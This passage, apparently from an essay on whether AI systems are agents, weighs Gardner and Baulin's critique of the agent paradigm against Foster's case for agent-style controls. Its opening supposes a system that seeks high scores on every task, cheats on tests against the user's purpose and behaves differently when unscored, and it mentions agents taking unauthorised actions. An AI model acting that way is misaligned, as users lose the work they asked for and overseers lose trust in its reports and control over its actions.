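An intermediate possibility is that training that rewards high scores on thousands of tasks might produce a system that seeks a high score on every task, even when the user has asked for something else. Nobody would have assigned that goal, and the system would carry it from one job to the next, so it would count as an independent goal, though a narrow one. One instance of cheating on a test wouldn't show whether a system has this goal. Researchers would need to see how it behaves when cheating would raise its score but defeat the user's stated purpose, and when nobody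 is scoring it.

*Aren't AIs just tools?* claims that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. If that is right, greater ability would come with more overreach, at least under current training methods. That overreach would also weaken the commercial case for agents. Every unauthorised action gives companies a reason to reintroduce human oversight, which increases *h* in the calculation above and reduces the advantage of speed.

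### Does the agent framework limit research?

Some researchers think the focus on agents has made AI research too narrow. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, argue that the concept of an agent comes from human psychology and economics and that nobody has defined it consistently. They note that some formal definitions would count thermostats and even soap bubbles as agents.

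They describe language-model agents as a facade. In their view, the real work consists of mathematical operations on large arrays of numbers, and calling these beliefs or plans adds no precision. They worry that engineers will try to build vague mental states instead of improving the operations. They recommend studying models of the world, intelligence spread across many interacting parts, and materials whose physical properties do some of the computing.

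Gardner and Baulin's objection to careless psychological language is reasonable, but a description can be useful without mentioning the underlying mathematics. For example, an observer can predict a chess engine's moves from its apparent aims. Gardner and Baulin also reserve full autonomy for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which at present means only organisms, so they use life as the standard instead of humans.

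Their positive proposal is harder to assess because it is a research programme rather than a working system. It does fit the evidence that pre-training, which trains a model only to predict, produces much of what later makes an agent useful. If researchers had insisted that intelligence could come only from agents pursuing rewards, they might have neglected pre-training.

Foster takes almost the opposite view, that computer science needs the concept of an agent more than it used to. An ordinary program follows instructions written in advance, so operators can control it by controlling those instructions. An agent decides what to do while it is running, so operators also have to specify how much it may spend, what authority it has and when it must ask for help. These are practical reasons for treating a system as an agent once it is acting, and they don't depend on whether its agency is as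 deep as an organism's.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they are useful for different tasks. Someone setting a spending limit for the bakery's agent needs to know its goal and which tools it can use. To investigate how the model recognised the fault in the order form, it may be more useful to study the network's calculations. Those could be much the same whether the model then repaired the form or only told the baker what was wrong.
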